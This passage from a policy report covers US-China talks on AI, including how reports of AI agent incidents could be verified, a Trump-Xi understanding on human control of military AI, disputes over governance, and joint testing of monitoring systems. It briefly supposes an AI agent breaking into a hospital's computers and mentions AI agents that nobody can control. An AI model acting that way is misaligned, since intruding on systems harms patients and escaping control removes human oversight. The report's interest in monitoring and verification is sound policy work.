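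Such reports would be only partly verifiable. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, China could compare the American account with what it found on the machines. If the agent never left an American laboratory, China would probably have to take the report on trust.

Bessent has also mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place.

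In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi reached their unwritten understanding on military decisions. Rediff quotes a statement from China's official news agency that is more general than Bessent's account and is about keeping AI under human control.

The two governments also disagree about who should govern AI. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). This disagreement makes an international inspection body hard to imagine for now. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech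 disputes linger*.

The two sides' plan to share good practice in testing models could still be useful to inspectors. A state with weaker AI struggles to design tests that are hard enough and could learn from the stronger state's methods. The stronger state, however, might not want to reveal what it tests for. Daley suggests going further by having laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists test what different monitoring systems can detect, what secrets they leak and how quickly they give warning. They could begin with separate national or unofficial exercises, before either government agrees to inspections by the other.
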